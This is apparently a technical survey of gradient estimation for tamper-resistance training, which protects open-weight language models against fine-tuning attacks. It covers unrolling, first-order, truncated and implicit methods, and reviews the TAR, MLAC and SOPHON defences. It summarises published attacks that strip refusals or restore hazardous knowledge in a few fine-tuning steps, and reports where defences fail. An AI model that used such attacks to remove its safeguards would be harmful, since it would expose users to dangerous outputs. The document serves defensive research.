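# Estimating the gradient of post-attack loss in tamper-resistance training: full, first-order, truncated and implicit methods

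## The gradient a defender needs

Tamper-resistance training prepares a language model for release so that its safeguards survive later retraining by outsiders. The developer repeatedly simulates attacks on a copy of the model and adjusts the original weights so that the attacked copy stays safe. Choosing the adjustment requires the derivative of the attacked copy's safety with respect to the weights before the attack. The exact derivative takes a lot of computation for large models, so almost every published defence uses a less demanding substitute.

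### Open weights and fine-tuning attacks

Anyone can download and retrain the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. Developers usually add safeguards late in training, by teaching the model to refuse harmful requests or by suppressing dangerous knowledge. A company that keeps its model behind an interface can monitor how people use it, but once the weights are public, nobody can stop a user from running a fine-tuning attack, which is further training on harmful data to undo the refusals or restore the knowledge.

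Such an attack can be very short. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on ten harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They made five passes with all ten examples in each batch, so the attack took five gradient steps. The share of test requests that drew a maximally harmful answer rose from 0.3% to 50%. Training on a hundred examples instead raised it to 80%, and a single pass over Alpaca, a harmless instruction-following dataset, raised it to 16.1%. The five-step result suggested to them that safety training makes only "relatively surface-level changes" to a model. Fragility is also expected mathematically, because ordinary safety training lowers a loss only at the released weights and puts no condition on the points a few steps away.

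Newer models have the same weakness. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) attacked 21 open-weight models, five of them with published defences, and searched over 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on StrongREJECT's 0-to-1 scale while reducing the model's score on a general-knowledge test by no more than a tenth.

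*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sets out the threat model, meaning the assumptions about what the attacker can do. The defender acts once, before release. The attacker then has the weights and chooses the data, loss, optimiser, learning-rate schedule and number of updates. The attacker wants a model that complies with harmful requests and is still competent, so an attack that destroys the model's competence fails. Requiring competence matters in practice. When Hossain and colleagues dropped their limit on lost capability, the most "harmful" version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on the knowledge test, where the original had scored 59%. Most work also assumes a limit on the attacker's compute, if only because an attacker with a pre-training budget could simply train an unguarded model, as *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues,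 2024) points out.

Resistance is how much safety the released model keeps under real fine-tuning attacks, for a given loss of general capability from the defense. If capability didn't matter, the problem would be trivial, because a developer could overwrite the weights with noise.

### Training against a simulated attack

The idea of choosing weights for how they perform after further training comes from meta-learning, the study of models that learn new tasks quickly. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML, a method for finding starting weights that perform well on a new task after a few gradient steps. MAML evaluates the loss after those steps and minimises it over the starting weights. A defender can use the same construction with the opposite goal of making the new task hard to learn, as *Self-Destructing Models*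 (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) did in an early small-scale experiment.

Write θ for the original weights, a list of several billion numbers. The defender copies them, sets θ_0 = θ, and runs K steps of harmful fine-tuning on the copy:

θ_(t+1) = θ_t − η ∇L_att(θ_t), for t = 0, 1, …, K − 1.

Here L_att is the attacker's loss, which is low when the model reproduces the harmful answers, ∇L_att is its gradient, and η is the learning rate. These K steps are the simulated attack, or inner loop. At the end the defender evaluates a different loss, L_def, which is low when the attacked copy behaves safely; the average prediction loss on refusals is one choice. Regarded as a function of the original weights, this is the post-attack loss:

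F(θ) = L_def(θ_K).

The defender's update, or outer loop, changes θ to reduce F. In practice the defender adds a second loss, evaluated at θ itself, to preserve the model's ordinary abilities, but its gradient is routine to compute. Zloczower and colleagues sorted fifteen defences by the form of their training loss and placed six of them, wholly or in part, under this "look-ahead" pattern.

Real fine-tuning differs from the formula in two ways. Each step uses a fresh batch of data, so L_att varies slightly from step to step, but this does not change the derivation below. Most attackers also use an optimiser such as AdamW, which keeps running averages of the gradients and rescales each step. This changes the form of the individual factors, but the attack is still a chain of steps, so the chain rule still applies.

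### The exact meta-gradient

Three objects from calculus are needed: the gradient, the Hessian and the Jacobian. The gradient of a loss lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises when that weight alone increases. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Multiplying the Hessian by a small change in the weights gives approximately the resulting change in the gradient. The Hessian is positive in directions where the loss curves upward, zero where the loss is flat or slopes evenly, and negative where it curves downward. A Jacobian is the equivalent of a gradient for a function that returns a list of numbers. An attack takes in one set of weights and returns another, so it has a Jacobian. This attack Jacobian describes how the attacked weights change when the original weights change slightly.

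The meta-gradient is the gradient of F with respect to θ. Write H_t for the Hessian of L_att at θ_t, and take an attack of one step, K = 1. Suppose the defender shifts the original weights by a small vector ε. The starting point of the attack moves by ε. The attacker's gradient changes as well, by H_0ε, because the attacker now computes it at a different point. After the step, the attacked copy has therefore moved by ε − ηH_0ε, or (I − ηH_0)ε, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector as it is. The effect on L_def is the inner product of this displacement with the gradient of L_def at θ_1, and so

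∇F(θ) = (I − ηH_0) ∇L_def(θ_1).

For K = 2, the second step starts from a displacement of (I − ηH_0)ε and transforms it in the same way, using the curvature at θ_1. The displacement at the end is (I − ηH_1)(I − ηH_0)ε. Passing from displacements to gradients means transposing this product. Hessians are symmetric, so the only effect is to reverse the order:

∇F(θ) = (I − ηH_0)(I − ηH_1) ∇L_def(θ_2).

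If we write g for ∇L_def(θ_2), the product expands to g − η(H_0 + H_1)g + η²H_0H_1g. The first term is the plain gradient at the attacked weights. The second term contains a separate correction for each attack step, and the third arises because the second step acts on a displacement that the first step has already altered.

Every further step adds one factor. For an attack of K steps,

∇F(θ) = (I − ηH_0)(I − ηH_1) ⋯ (I − ηH_(K−1)) ∇L_def(θ_K).

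Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018) derive this product for MAML in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, and *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) contains the same derivation for a harmful fine-tuning run. Nobody writes the matrices out, because a Hessian for eight billion weights would have about 6 × 10¹⁹ entries. The formula only requires multiplying a Hessian by a vector, which, as Finn and colleagues note, standard software can do with an additional backward pass through the model.

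Each factor describes how one later attack step affects a change that the defender makes now. Along a direction in which the attacker's loss has curvature h, the factor multiplies the change by 1 − ηh. If h is positive, the step shrinks the change when ηh is below one, removes it when ηh equals one, and reverses its sign when ηh is above one. If h is zero, the step leaves the change unaltered. If h is negative, the step amplifies the change, so a small adjustment before release grows into a large difference after the attack.

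These effects compound. Suppose for simplicity that the curvature stays constant along the attack and that ηh = 0.01, so each step removes 1% of the change. After 64 steps 53% of it remains, and after 500 steps less than 1%. With ηh = −0.01, the change nearly doubles after 64 steps and grows to about 145 times its original size after 500. The exact meta-gradient therefore gives little weight to changes that the attack will undo and much more to those it will magnify.

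In each factor I − ηH_t, the identity carries the defender's change to the weights forward. The term −ηH_t gives the attacker's reaction, the change in their next step caused by that change in the weights. Dropping this term amounts to assuming that the attacker would take the same steps from any starting point.

The approaches to computing the meta-gradient differ in where they cut the product:

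- Unrolling makes no cut: it backpropagates through every step of the simulated attack and so keeps all K factors.
- The first-order estimate replaces the entire product with the identity, as Nichol and colleagues describe, and applies ∇L_def(θ_K) directly to the original weights.
- Truncated backpropagation keeps the factors of some steps, usually the last few, and replaces the others with the identity.
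- Implicit differentiation, the approach of *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* (2019), does without the product and solves for the attack Jacobian from the condition that holds where the attack has converged.

### A wrong gradient and a wrong objective

A defender's update can go wrong in two ways that look alike from outside, because in both cases an attacker breaks the released model.

The defender may simulate the right attack but still miscalculate the gradient. Estimator bias is the systematic difference between the estimated meta-gradient and the exact one, and averaging over more batches does not remove it. According to *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024), the bias from ignoring the Jacobian in first-order MAML is irreducible.

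The defender may also compute the exact gradient for an attack that differs from the real one. Simulating an attack with fewer steps, milder data or a lower learning rate changes F itself. A defender who unrolls a ten-step attack exactly has no estimator bias, but may still release a model whose safeguards fail at step fifty. Some mismatch is hard to avoid, because the attacker picks the budget after seeing the weights. Tamirisa and colleagues, for instance, trained against attacks of 64 steps and by default tested with 500.

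An experiment by Hossain and colleagues comes close to isolating the mismatch. They tuned the settings of two defences against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data, and then attacked the resulting models at both weak and full strength. Tuning one of the defences, Booster, reduced harmfulness after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. On Qwen3-8B, at least, any bias in Booster's gradient did not prevent it from succeeding against the attack used for tuning. Under the full-strength attack, no configuration of either defence on any of the three models scored below 0.82. The experiment does not rule out that a better gradient would have helped at full strength.

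Longer attacks give similar results. Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to four models and fine-tuned each resulting model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs at three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful after fine-tuning than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. But only two of the six defences simulate an attack during training, so most of those runs provide no evidence about meta-gradients.

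For one common case the two errors can be written side by side. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* considers a defender who uses the first-order estimate with a simulated attack of T_train steps, while the real attack has T_test steps, at least as many. The data and the learning rate are the same in both. The relative error σ is the distance between the defender's estimate and the exact meta-gradient for the real attack, divided by the length of the latter. For small η,

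σ ≤ η M₋ T_test + η M₊ G (T_test − T_train) + terms of order η².

M₋ and M₊ are upper limits on the curvature of the attacker's and the defender's loss, and G limits how large the attacker's gradient can be relative to the defender's. The proof compares both the exact meta-gradient and the defender's estimate with the plain gradient of L_def at the end of the real attack. This plain gradient differs from the exact meta-gradient because it drops the Jacobian, which gives the first term, and from the defender's estimate because the defender stops the simulation early, which gives the second.

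This is only an upper bound on the error. Its second term compares plain gradients, so it does not apply to a defender who unrolls a short attack exactly. The bound does show that the two terms need separate remedies. Lengthening the simulated attack until T_train equals T_test makes the second term vanish, but it does not change the first term, which does not contain T_train.

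## Backpropagating through the whole attack

Unrolling computes the exact meta-gradient by differentiating through the whole simulated attack as a single computation. Standard machine-learning software can do this with one forward pass through the attack and one backward pass.

### The two passes

In the forward pass the defender runs the K attack steps and saves the weights θ_0, θ_1, …, θ_(K−1), together with the batch of data for each step. The defender then computes the gradient of L_def at the attacked weights. Call this vector u_K. The backward pass goes through the steps in reverse order and corrects the vector once per step:

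u_t = u_(t+1) − η H_t u_(t+1), for t = K − 1, …, 1, 0.

Each u_t is the gradient of the final loss with respect to the weights after t attack steps, so u_0 is the meta-gradient. *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (Shaban, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) gives this recursion for a more general problem, in which the quantity being optimised may affect every step, as a learning rate does. In tamper-resistance training, the original weights enter only at the start of the attack, so the defender needs to carry only one vector back through the steps.

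Backpropagating through the whole attack is feasible because it multiplies the factors in reverse order, so each one multiplies a vector and returns a vector. If the defender multiplied them in forward order, they would have to store the attack Jacobian itself, which has as many entries as a Hessian.

Each Hessian-vector product takes only one more differentiation. The inner product of the attacker's gradient with a fixed vector u is a single number that depends on the weights, and the gradient of that number is exactly Hu. For example, the loss x²y, with weights x and y, has gradient (2xy, x²), whose inner product with u = (3, 1) is 6xy + x². Differentiating again gives (6y + 2x, 6x), which is (14, 6) at x = 1, y = 2. Multiplying the full Hessian by u gives the same answer. The second differentiation takes two to three times the operations of an ordinary backward pass, according to *Optimizing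 ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025).

Memory is the harder constraint. By default, differentiation software stores every intermediate value of every attack step, which Engstrom and colleagues estimate would take terabytes even for a toy model that recognises handwritten digits. Saving only the weights between steps and recomputing the rest during the backward pass removes most of that, but still leaves K copies of the weights. Checkpointing reduces memory further by recomputing some of the weights too. In a 64-step attack, the defender might save every eighth set of weights, then rerun each eight-step segment from its saved start when the backward pass reaches it. This reduces the peak from 64 sets of weights in memory to about 16, but runs the attack's forward steps twice. The rerun has to reproduce the first run exactly, including the order of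 the data and any random choices.

### When the attacker uses Adam

The recursion above assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, the optimiser behind AdamW, keeps two running averages for each weight: m, an average of past gradients, and s, an average of their squares. Leaving out some small corrections, a step with gradient g_t is

m_(t+1) = β₁m_t + (1 − β₁)g_t,

s_(t+1) = β₂s_t + (1 − β₂)g_t²,

θ_(t+1) = θ_t − η m_(t+1) / (√s_(t+1) + ε),

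where β₁ and β₂ are constants slightly below one and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Both averages start at zero whatever the original weights are. After the first step they contain g_0, which depends on the original weights, and they carry its influence into every later step. A change in θ therefore reaches the attacked weights through both the weights and the averages, so the backward pass has to carry three vectors, one each for θ, m and s. The vectors for m and s begin at zero because L_def depends only on the final weights. The two extra vectors do not multiply the work, though. Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) write out the recursion for a general optimiser in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, and the Hessian appears in it only where the gradient g_t does. One can therefore add up how the final loss responds to g_t by all routes and then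 multiply by the Hessian once.

Backpropagating through Adam can produce an infinite or undefined derivative, because Adam's update includes a square root, which has infinite slope at zero. This can happen for a weight that has had no gradient so far, such as the embedding of a word absent from the attack data. Adding a small constant under the root prevents it.

Simulating plain gradient descent instead would be simpler, but an exact gradient for the wrong optimiser may be of little use. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) used exact meta-gradients to train a text generator whose output would alter a second model in a chosen way, for instance by writing a small image into its weights. The method worked when they differentiated through Adam but failed when they differentiated through plain gradient descent, even if the second model later trained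 with Adam. A defender who unrolls the wrong optimiser makes the same kind of substitution, although their work was not about defence.

Adam also triples what the defender must save. For an 8-billion-parameter model in 32-bit precision, the weights take 32 gigabytes and the two averages take 64, so the 64 states of a 64-step attack take about 6.1 terabytes. Checkpointing every eighth step reduces this to about 1.5 terabytes, which is still far more than the roughly 80 gigabytes of memory on a single high-end GPU.

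### MLAC

Henderson and colleagues avoided the memory problem by applying their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), to BERT-tiny, a text model with only about four million parameters. They differentiated through the attack with "higher", a library that makes PyTorch training loops differentiable.

The data were professional biographies, each labelled with the subject's occupation and gender. The model had to remain good at identifying occupation but become hard to train to identify gender. The gender task represented a scenario in which a government adapts a public model to pick out members of a minority. Henderson and colleagues replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their", because otherwise even a randomly initialised model learned the gender task to over 90% accuracy from ten examples.

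In each round of MLAC, a simulated attacker takes the current weights, attaches a head (a final layer that turns the model's internal features into a gender prediction) and trains for K steps. The defender measures the gender loss after each step and averages these losses. It then changes the original weights to raise that average while lowering the loss on occupations. Each round also adjusts the attacker's starting head and learning rate to lower the average, so as to make the next attack stronger. Unrolling gives the derivatives for these too, because both affect the attacked model through the same chain of steps.

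Averaging the loss over the attack steps changes the backward pass slightly. At each step, the defender adds the gradient of the loss measured there, divided by K, to the vector passed back from later steps. Contributions from early steps pass through few factors, however long the attack is. The third step's contribution, for example, passes through only three, while the last step's passes through all K.

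When there are only two labels, a model can reach a very high loss by being reliably wrong, and an attacker then only needs to swap the labels. To prevent this, Henderson and colleagues fit the best linear rescaling of the model's output before measuring the loss. This refinement improved blocking modestly.

After 50,000 rounds of MLAC training, they attacked the resulting model. Each attacker had a small set of examples and 50 trials to search over the learning rate, batch size, number of steps and choice of layers to freeze. The attacker could even tune these settings on the data used for the final score. Over six repetitions, MLAC held performance on the gender task to about that of a randomly initialised model, at every amount of data tested. The MLAC model still learned the occupation task from few examples better than the original BERT-tiny did, but it had trained on that task throughout.

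The defence's success depended on the depth of the simulated attack, K. With K = 0, the defender removes gender information from the released weights without simulating any training, and fine-tuning recovered it as though the defence were absent. With K = 16, attackers who trained for up to 1,000 steps did little better than from a random start. Henderson and colleagues conclude that meta-learning is "genuinely necessary". However, changing K changed the objective, and they used the exact gradient at every depth. They did not test a 16-step simulated attack with the Jacobian left out, so the result is good evidence for simulating an attack but does not show whether the curvature terms contributed anything.

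The result also comes from a four-million-parameter classifier and attackers with little data, and the 1,000-step figure comes from the developers' own test. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers on tamper resistance often report defences surviving thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while the best defences last only several hundred when outside teams attack them.

### Vanishing and exploding meta-gradients

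An exact gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, but the defender takes finite steps using a limited number of sampled batches. When the attack has many steps, the exact gradient can become useless for guiding the defender's steps, in two opposite ways.

Suppose first that the attack converges to the same weights from any nearby start. The attacked model then barely depends on the original weights, so the post-attack loss is almost constant and its gradient is close to zero. Every factor in the backward pass shrinks the vector, so the gradient shrinks exponentially in K. The small gradient is accurate, because small changes to the original weights really do not help. But the defender also adds a gradient that preserves the model's ordinary abilities, and this one does not shrink, so it soon dominates the combined update. The signal is therefore weakest against a reliable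 attack, which is the kind the defender most needs to stop. Henderson and colleagues picture a successful defence as a starting point from which the attacker gets stuck in a poor local optimum. To reach such a point, the defender may have to leave the region where all attacks converge to the same weights, and the gradient inside that region does not necessarily point out of it.

The meta-gradient explodes when the factors amplify changes instead, which happens where the curvature is downward or where ηh exceeds two. In the second case, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started. Suppose the factor is 1.1 per step along one direction and 0.9 along another. After 64 steps, a change along the first has grown about 446-fold, and a change along the second has shrunk to about a thousandth of its original size. The meta-gradient then points almost entirely along the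 first direction. It is also valid only very close to θ, because moving θ by 0.01 along that direction would move the attacked weights by about 4.5 if the curvature stayed the same, and over such a distance it probably does not.

In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) trace this failure to chaos, in which tiny initial differences grow exponentially. In one experiment they trained a small network on handwritten digits with a learned optimiser, itself a neural network, and differentiated the result with respect to the optimiser's parameters. With few training steps, the loss was a smooth function of those parameters. With more steps it became jagged in places, even though the batch of data was fixed and nothing in the run was random. Averaging the loss over random perturbations made it smooth again, but the variance of the exact gradients grew exponentially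 with the number of steps at some settings and only modestly at others. They plotted the loss along a direction in parameter space that they had chosen from ten candidates because it showed the instability well, and many random directions looked harmless.

Another of their experiments shows how much the gradients depend on the starting point. They simulated discs packing into a box and differentiated the final energy with respect to the size of the smaller discs. Earlier work had done this successfully by starting near a stable packing, where slightly different starting points lead to the same arrangement. From random starting points, the final arrangement varied widely and the gradients became extremely noisy.

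The exact gradients are unbiased but can have high variance. Averaging them over enough simulated attacks gives the right answer, but if their size grows exponentially with K, so does the number of attacks needed. A common remedy is clipping, which caps the size of each gradient. Metz and colleagues tried it on a simulated four-legged robot with gradients through 400 steps, and no combination of learning rate and clipping strength taught the robot to walk. Metz and colleagues often prefer black-box methods, which perturb the parameters at random and observe the resulting loss. These methods avoid the product of Jacobians, but they become less efficient as the number of parameters grows, which is a serious drawback with billions of weights.

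A sufficiently small learning rate can keep fine-tuning from becoming chaotic because it keeps every factor close to the identity, and Metz and colleagues list this as one remedy. But a defender who simulates only attacks with small learning rates gets a stable gradient for an attack that may not occur.

Engstrom and colleagues met the same trouble at larger scale, where the exact meta-gradients of standard training runs were often infinite and generally unhelpful. They altered the training procedure until its outcome responded smoothly to small changes, a property they call metasmoothness. To measure it, they train three times, shifting the setting of interest by the same small amount between runs, and check whether each weight keeps moving in the same direction. For an image classifier, widening the network, scaling down its output and moving the normalisation layers ahead of the activation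 functions all helped. Meta-gradients were more effective when the procedure was smoother, though accuracy fell slightly.

A defender can smooth the simulated attack, but a real attacker may train without smoothing. One data-poisoning experiment suggests how much effectiveness a defender might lose as a result. It used meta-gradients to corrupt 2.5% of an image dataset so that models trained on it would perform badly. The corrupted images reduced accuracy from about 92% to 78% under the smoothed training procedure, and from 92.8% to 82.6% under an ordinary one. Most of the effect carried over, which is encouraging for a defender, though poisoning an image classifier is very different from protecting a language model.

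### How far exact meta-gradients now scale

Those experiments used REPLAY, an algorithm that applies checkpointing recursively. It divides the training run into k segments and saves the state at the start of each, then divides each segment the same way when the backward pass reaches it. For T training steps, it stores on the order of k log_k(T) states and runs the training 1 + log_k(T) times. With T = 64 and k = 4, that is about 12 states and four runs. Engstrom and colleagues designed it for thousands of training steps and used it on models of up to two billion parameters.

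The REPLAY work optimised training data and learning rates, but its computation is close to the defender's. REPLAY computes the gradient with respect to every intermediate state back to the first, which contains the starting weights, so when the attack updates all the weights, the defender's meta-gradient is a by-product. The experiment on Gemma-2B, Google's language model, was easier in one respect because it trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, so each saved state was much smaller than the full model.

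Kemaev and colleagues reduced the memory needed within each step. Because a Hessian is symmetric, the software can compute its product with a vector by applying forward-mode differentiation to the gradient calculation, which avoids storing that calculation's intermediate values. One of their test problems was MAML, which optimises the starting weights, as a defence does. Their changes cut GPU memory use on MAML from 180 to 55 gigabytes for a 489-million-parameter model. They extended the comparison to 16 billion parameters, but only as a memory benchmark with two inner steps. The method doesn't reduce the memory needed for saved weights and optimiser states, which account for most of the memory use once the rest has shrunk.

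The closest technical precedent for a large-scale defence comes from work on long documents. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) built a language model that keeps training as it reads, taking one gradient step for every thousand or so tokens. They chose its starting weights by differentiating through those steps. Their largest model had three billion parameters and took about 128 inner steps on a text of 128,000 tokens, twice the 64 steps that Tamirisa and colleagues simulated in their defence. The inner steps update only the MLP layers, because updating the attention, embedding or normalisation layers destabilised the outer loop. To limit computation, they update these layers only in the last quarter of the network. Very small batches also risked exploding gradients. A defender could impose the same limits on a simulated attack, but a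 real attacker can update any layer.

Work from 2026 has done more to find new uses for exact meta-gradients than to compute them over longer training runs. Thrush and colleagues differentiated through up to 96 Adam steps on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but had enough compute for only one step on larger models. More steps helped somewhat, and only a generator trained through all 96 reproduced its target image perfectly. *GUILD* (2026) uses REPLAY to estimate how much each recorded demonstration contributes to a robot's performance.

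None of these projects concerns tamper resistance, and no published defence appears to have used their methods. One practical obstacle is the number of gradients a defence needs. Engstrom and colleagues needed only a few meta-gradient steps to beat earlier methods of selecting image-and-text training data, and 50 steps to tune a learning-rate schedule. MLAC took 50,000 steps to protect a model about two thousand times smaller than an 8-billion-parameter one, and each step had to unroll a new simulated attack.

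## The first-order estimate

The first-order estimate needs neither the saved path nor the second derivatives that make unrolling expensive. The defender applies the gradient at the attacked weights directly to the original ones:

θ ← θ − β ∇L_def(θ_K),

where β is the defender's learning rate. For a 64-step attack, this costs 64 ordinary training steps and one more gradient. While the attack runs, the defender has to keep a copy of the original weights but nothing from the intermediate steps. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the copy takes 32 gigabytes instead of the terabytes that unrolling needs.

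### Three descriptions of the same calculation

Researchers in meta-learning call this method first-order MAML. Nichol and colleagues explain it by writing the attacked weights as the original weights plus the attack's K updates. First-order MAML treats those updates as constants, which makes the attack Jacobian the identity.

Tamirisa and colleagues describe the calculation as a straight-through estimator, a method for training networks that contain an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding. The forward pass performs the operation, which in tamper-resistance training is the entire attack, and the backward pass copies the gradient across it unchanged.

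The third description uses the attack vector, v = θ_K − θ. The defender holds v fixed and differentiates L_def(θ + v) with respect to θ. Since θ + v = θ_K, the result is again ∇L_def(θ_K).

The attack vector is constant only within one update. In the next round the defender attacks the new weights and obtains a new vector.

The first-order estimate uses only the weights at the end of the attack, so it works with any attack. The attack can use Adam, whose running averages complicate unrolling, and it can include steps that have no derivative.

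### TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues built a defence called tampering attack resistance (TAR) on this estimate. They don't differentiate through the attack because they say doing so "may not be feasible". They report no comparison with the exact gradient, even on a small model.

The TAR paper applies its method to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's 8-billion-parameter chat model, to remove knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks, training a separate model for each domain. The first phase installs an ordinary safeguard, which does not need to resist fine-tuning. The defender assigns a random vector to each token and trains the model until its internal activations on hazardous text line up with those vectors. Training on harmless text at the same time preserves the model's other abilities.

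The second phase consists of 750 rounds of simulated attacks. In each round, the defender:

1. runs 64 steps of fine-tuning on the current model with AdamW;
2. stops at intervals, for example every fourth step, to compute the gradient of L_def at the weights reached so far, always on the same held-out batch of hazardous text;
3. averages these gradients in a separate store;
4. returns to the original weights and updates them with the averaged gradient, multiplied by four, plus a gradient that preserves general ability.

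For biosecurity, the defender draws each attack from a set of six, made by combining three choices of data with two learning rates. One data choice starts with harmless text and switches to hazardous text partway through.

L_def is the negative entropy of the model's predictions. It is lowest when the model spreads its probability evenly over all possible next tokens, so a defender who minimises it leaves the attacker with a model that guesses at random on hazardous text. The gradient that preserves general ability comes from the ordinary prediction loss on harmless text and a penalty on drift in the internal activations.

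Because TAR measures the loss at several points, its estimate is an average of ∇L_def(θ_t) over the chosen steps. The gradient at step 4 omits four factors of the exact product and the one at step 64 omits all 64, so later gradients generally have larger errors. Taking the gradients separately also saves memory, because the defender can add each one to the store and discard the computation behind it. This helped TAR run on eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. The held-out batch follows a recommendation by Nichol and colleagues, who found that first-order meta-learning performed worse without properly separate data for the outer loss.

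Tamirisa and colleagues tested the biosecurity model in 2024 with 26 attacks of 500 steps each, varying the data, optimiser, learning rate and batch size. They measured hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%, and general ability with MMLU, a broad knowledge test, leaving out the related subjects. Removing each phase of training in turn gave these results:

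| Model | General knowledge before attack (%) | Biosecurity before attack (%) | Biosecurity after attack, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Initial safeguard only | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| Simulated attacks only | 62.5 | 47.3 | 35.5 |
| Both phases (TAR) | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

Almost all the resistance came from the phase that uses first-order gradients. The initial safeguard lowered accuracy before the attack but hardly changed accuracy after it, and it lowered the general-knowledge score by nearly eight points. These figures come from a corrected version of the work. In the first release, a software fault limited the test attacks to data orders that also occurred in training. After the fault was fixed, resistance was consistent across data orders for 500 steps but varied at 1,000.

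The table compares training on first-order gradients with training without simulated attacks, so it doesn't show how much an exact gradient would help. The choice of attacks to simulate did make a difference. When Tamirisa and colleagues left out the attack that switches from harmless to hazardous text, average accuracy after attack rose from 35.2% to 44.9%, with the gradient estimated the same way.

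TAR was much less successful at protecting refusals. Here L_def was a preference loss, which is low when the attacked model assigns more probability to refusals than to harmful answers. After the same five attacks using a separate harmful dataset, an average of 63.9% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% against the original model. TAR also reduced the model's conversation quality score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

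### SOPHON

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) also use this estimate in *SOPHON*, a defence for image models, although their pseudocode could be mistaken for unrolling. They simulate attacks of 50 Adam steps, sum the losses measured on separate data after every step, and write the update as the gradient of that sum with respect to the original weights. They then note that this gradient involves second-order terms and that they use the first-order approximation to reduce computation.

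SOPHON alternates between updates against simulated attacks and updates that maintain performance on the original task. To cover a range of attackers, it draws the learning rate at random from five values between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻² and varies the batch size.

Deng and colleagues used losses whose gradients shrink as the model gets worse at the restricted task. One of these pushes the predictions towards a uniform distribution, much as TAR's entropy loss does. They avoided reversing the sign of the attacker's loss because the gradient of the usual classification loss grows with the model's errors. A defender who tries to increase that loss therefore takes larger and larger steps, and training easily diverges.

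In their main test, they protected a classifier trained on ten simple image categories against fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, another ten-category dataset. After 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, a hundred times the length of the simulated attacks, the protected model reached 15.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. An unprotected model reached 84.8%, and one trained from scratch reached 62.7%. Accuracy on the original task fell from 99.6% to 96.2%.

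SOPHON did not transfer easily to language models. Tamirisa and colleagues adapted it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct but could not produce a usable model even after heavy tuning, and accuracy on general knowledge fell to 27.2%, close to chance. SOPHON and TAR both use first-order gradients, so that choice alone is unlikely to explain why SOPHON failed and TAR worked.

### What the estimate leaves out

An expansion for small attack steps shows what the defender loses by holding the attack vector fixed. Write a for the attacker's gradient ∇L_att(θ) and d for the defender's gradient ∇L_def(θ), both at the original weights, and H_att and H_def for the two Hessians there. A short attack moves the weights by approximately −ηKa, so the post-attack loss is

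F(θ) ≈ L_def(θ) − ηK (a · d).

The inner product a · d measures the agreement between the two gradients. It is positive when the attacker's steps lower the defender's loss and negative when they raise it. The defender can therefore reduce F either by lowering L_def at the original weights or by increasing a · d.

Both gradients depend on θ, so by the product rule the derivative of the agreement has two terms, H_def a and H_att d. The exact meta-gradient is

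∇F(θ) ≈ d − ηK (H_def a + H_att d).

The first-order estimate is the defender's gradient at the shifted point θ − ηKa:

∇L_def(θ_K) ≈ d − ηK H_def a.

The first-order estimate includes H_def a and omits H_att d. The included term describes how the defender's gradient changes along the attacker's path. The omitted term describes how the attacker's gradient changes when the defender moves the original weights. A defender can increase the agreement between the two gradients by turning either one towards the other, but the first-order estimate accounts only for changes in the defender's gradient. This looks like a serious omission for tamper resistance, where the aim is to alter what the attacker's steps accomplish.

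The effect of the omission depends on how the two losses are related. Suppose the defender only wants the attacker to fail and sets L_def = −L_att. Then d = −a and H_def = −H_att, so both terms equal −H_att a and the estimate keeps half of the correction. The exact gradient is −a + 2ηK H_att a, and the estimate is −a + ηK H_att a. At this level of approximation, the estimate equals the exact gradient for an attack half as long.

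Nichol and colleagues find the same factor of two in ordinary meta-learning, where the inner and outer losses use different random batches from one task. Swapping two such batches changes nothing on average, so the two terms have equal expected values. Nichol and colleagues also recount that Finn and colleagues found first-order MAML worked nearly as well as full MAML at learning new image categories from a few examples. This equality may help explain that result, which encouraged use of the estimate.

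The swap is not valid when the defender and the attacker use different losses. The remaining term is then generally not the gradient of any function, as a model with two weights, x and y, shows. Let L_att = ½x² and L_def = ½(x + y)². The attacker's gradient is (x, 0) and the defender's is (x + y, x + y), so their agreement is x² + xy. The included term, H_def a, is (x, x), and the omitted term, H_att d, is (x + y, 0). Their sum, (2x + y, x), is the gradient of the agreement. But no function has (x, x) as its gradient. Its slope in the x direction would change with y at rate 0, and its slope in the y direction would change with x at rate 1. For any smooth function, these two rates must be equal.

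The same problem arises unless the two losses curve along the same set of directions, because otherwise the product H_def H_att is not symmetric. A defender who follows such an estimate is not descending any single loss, so standard proofs that gradient descent converges do not apply.

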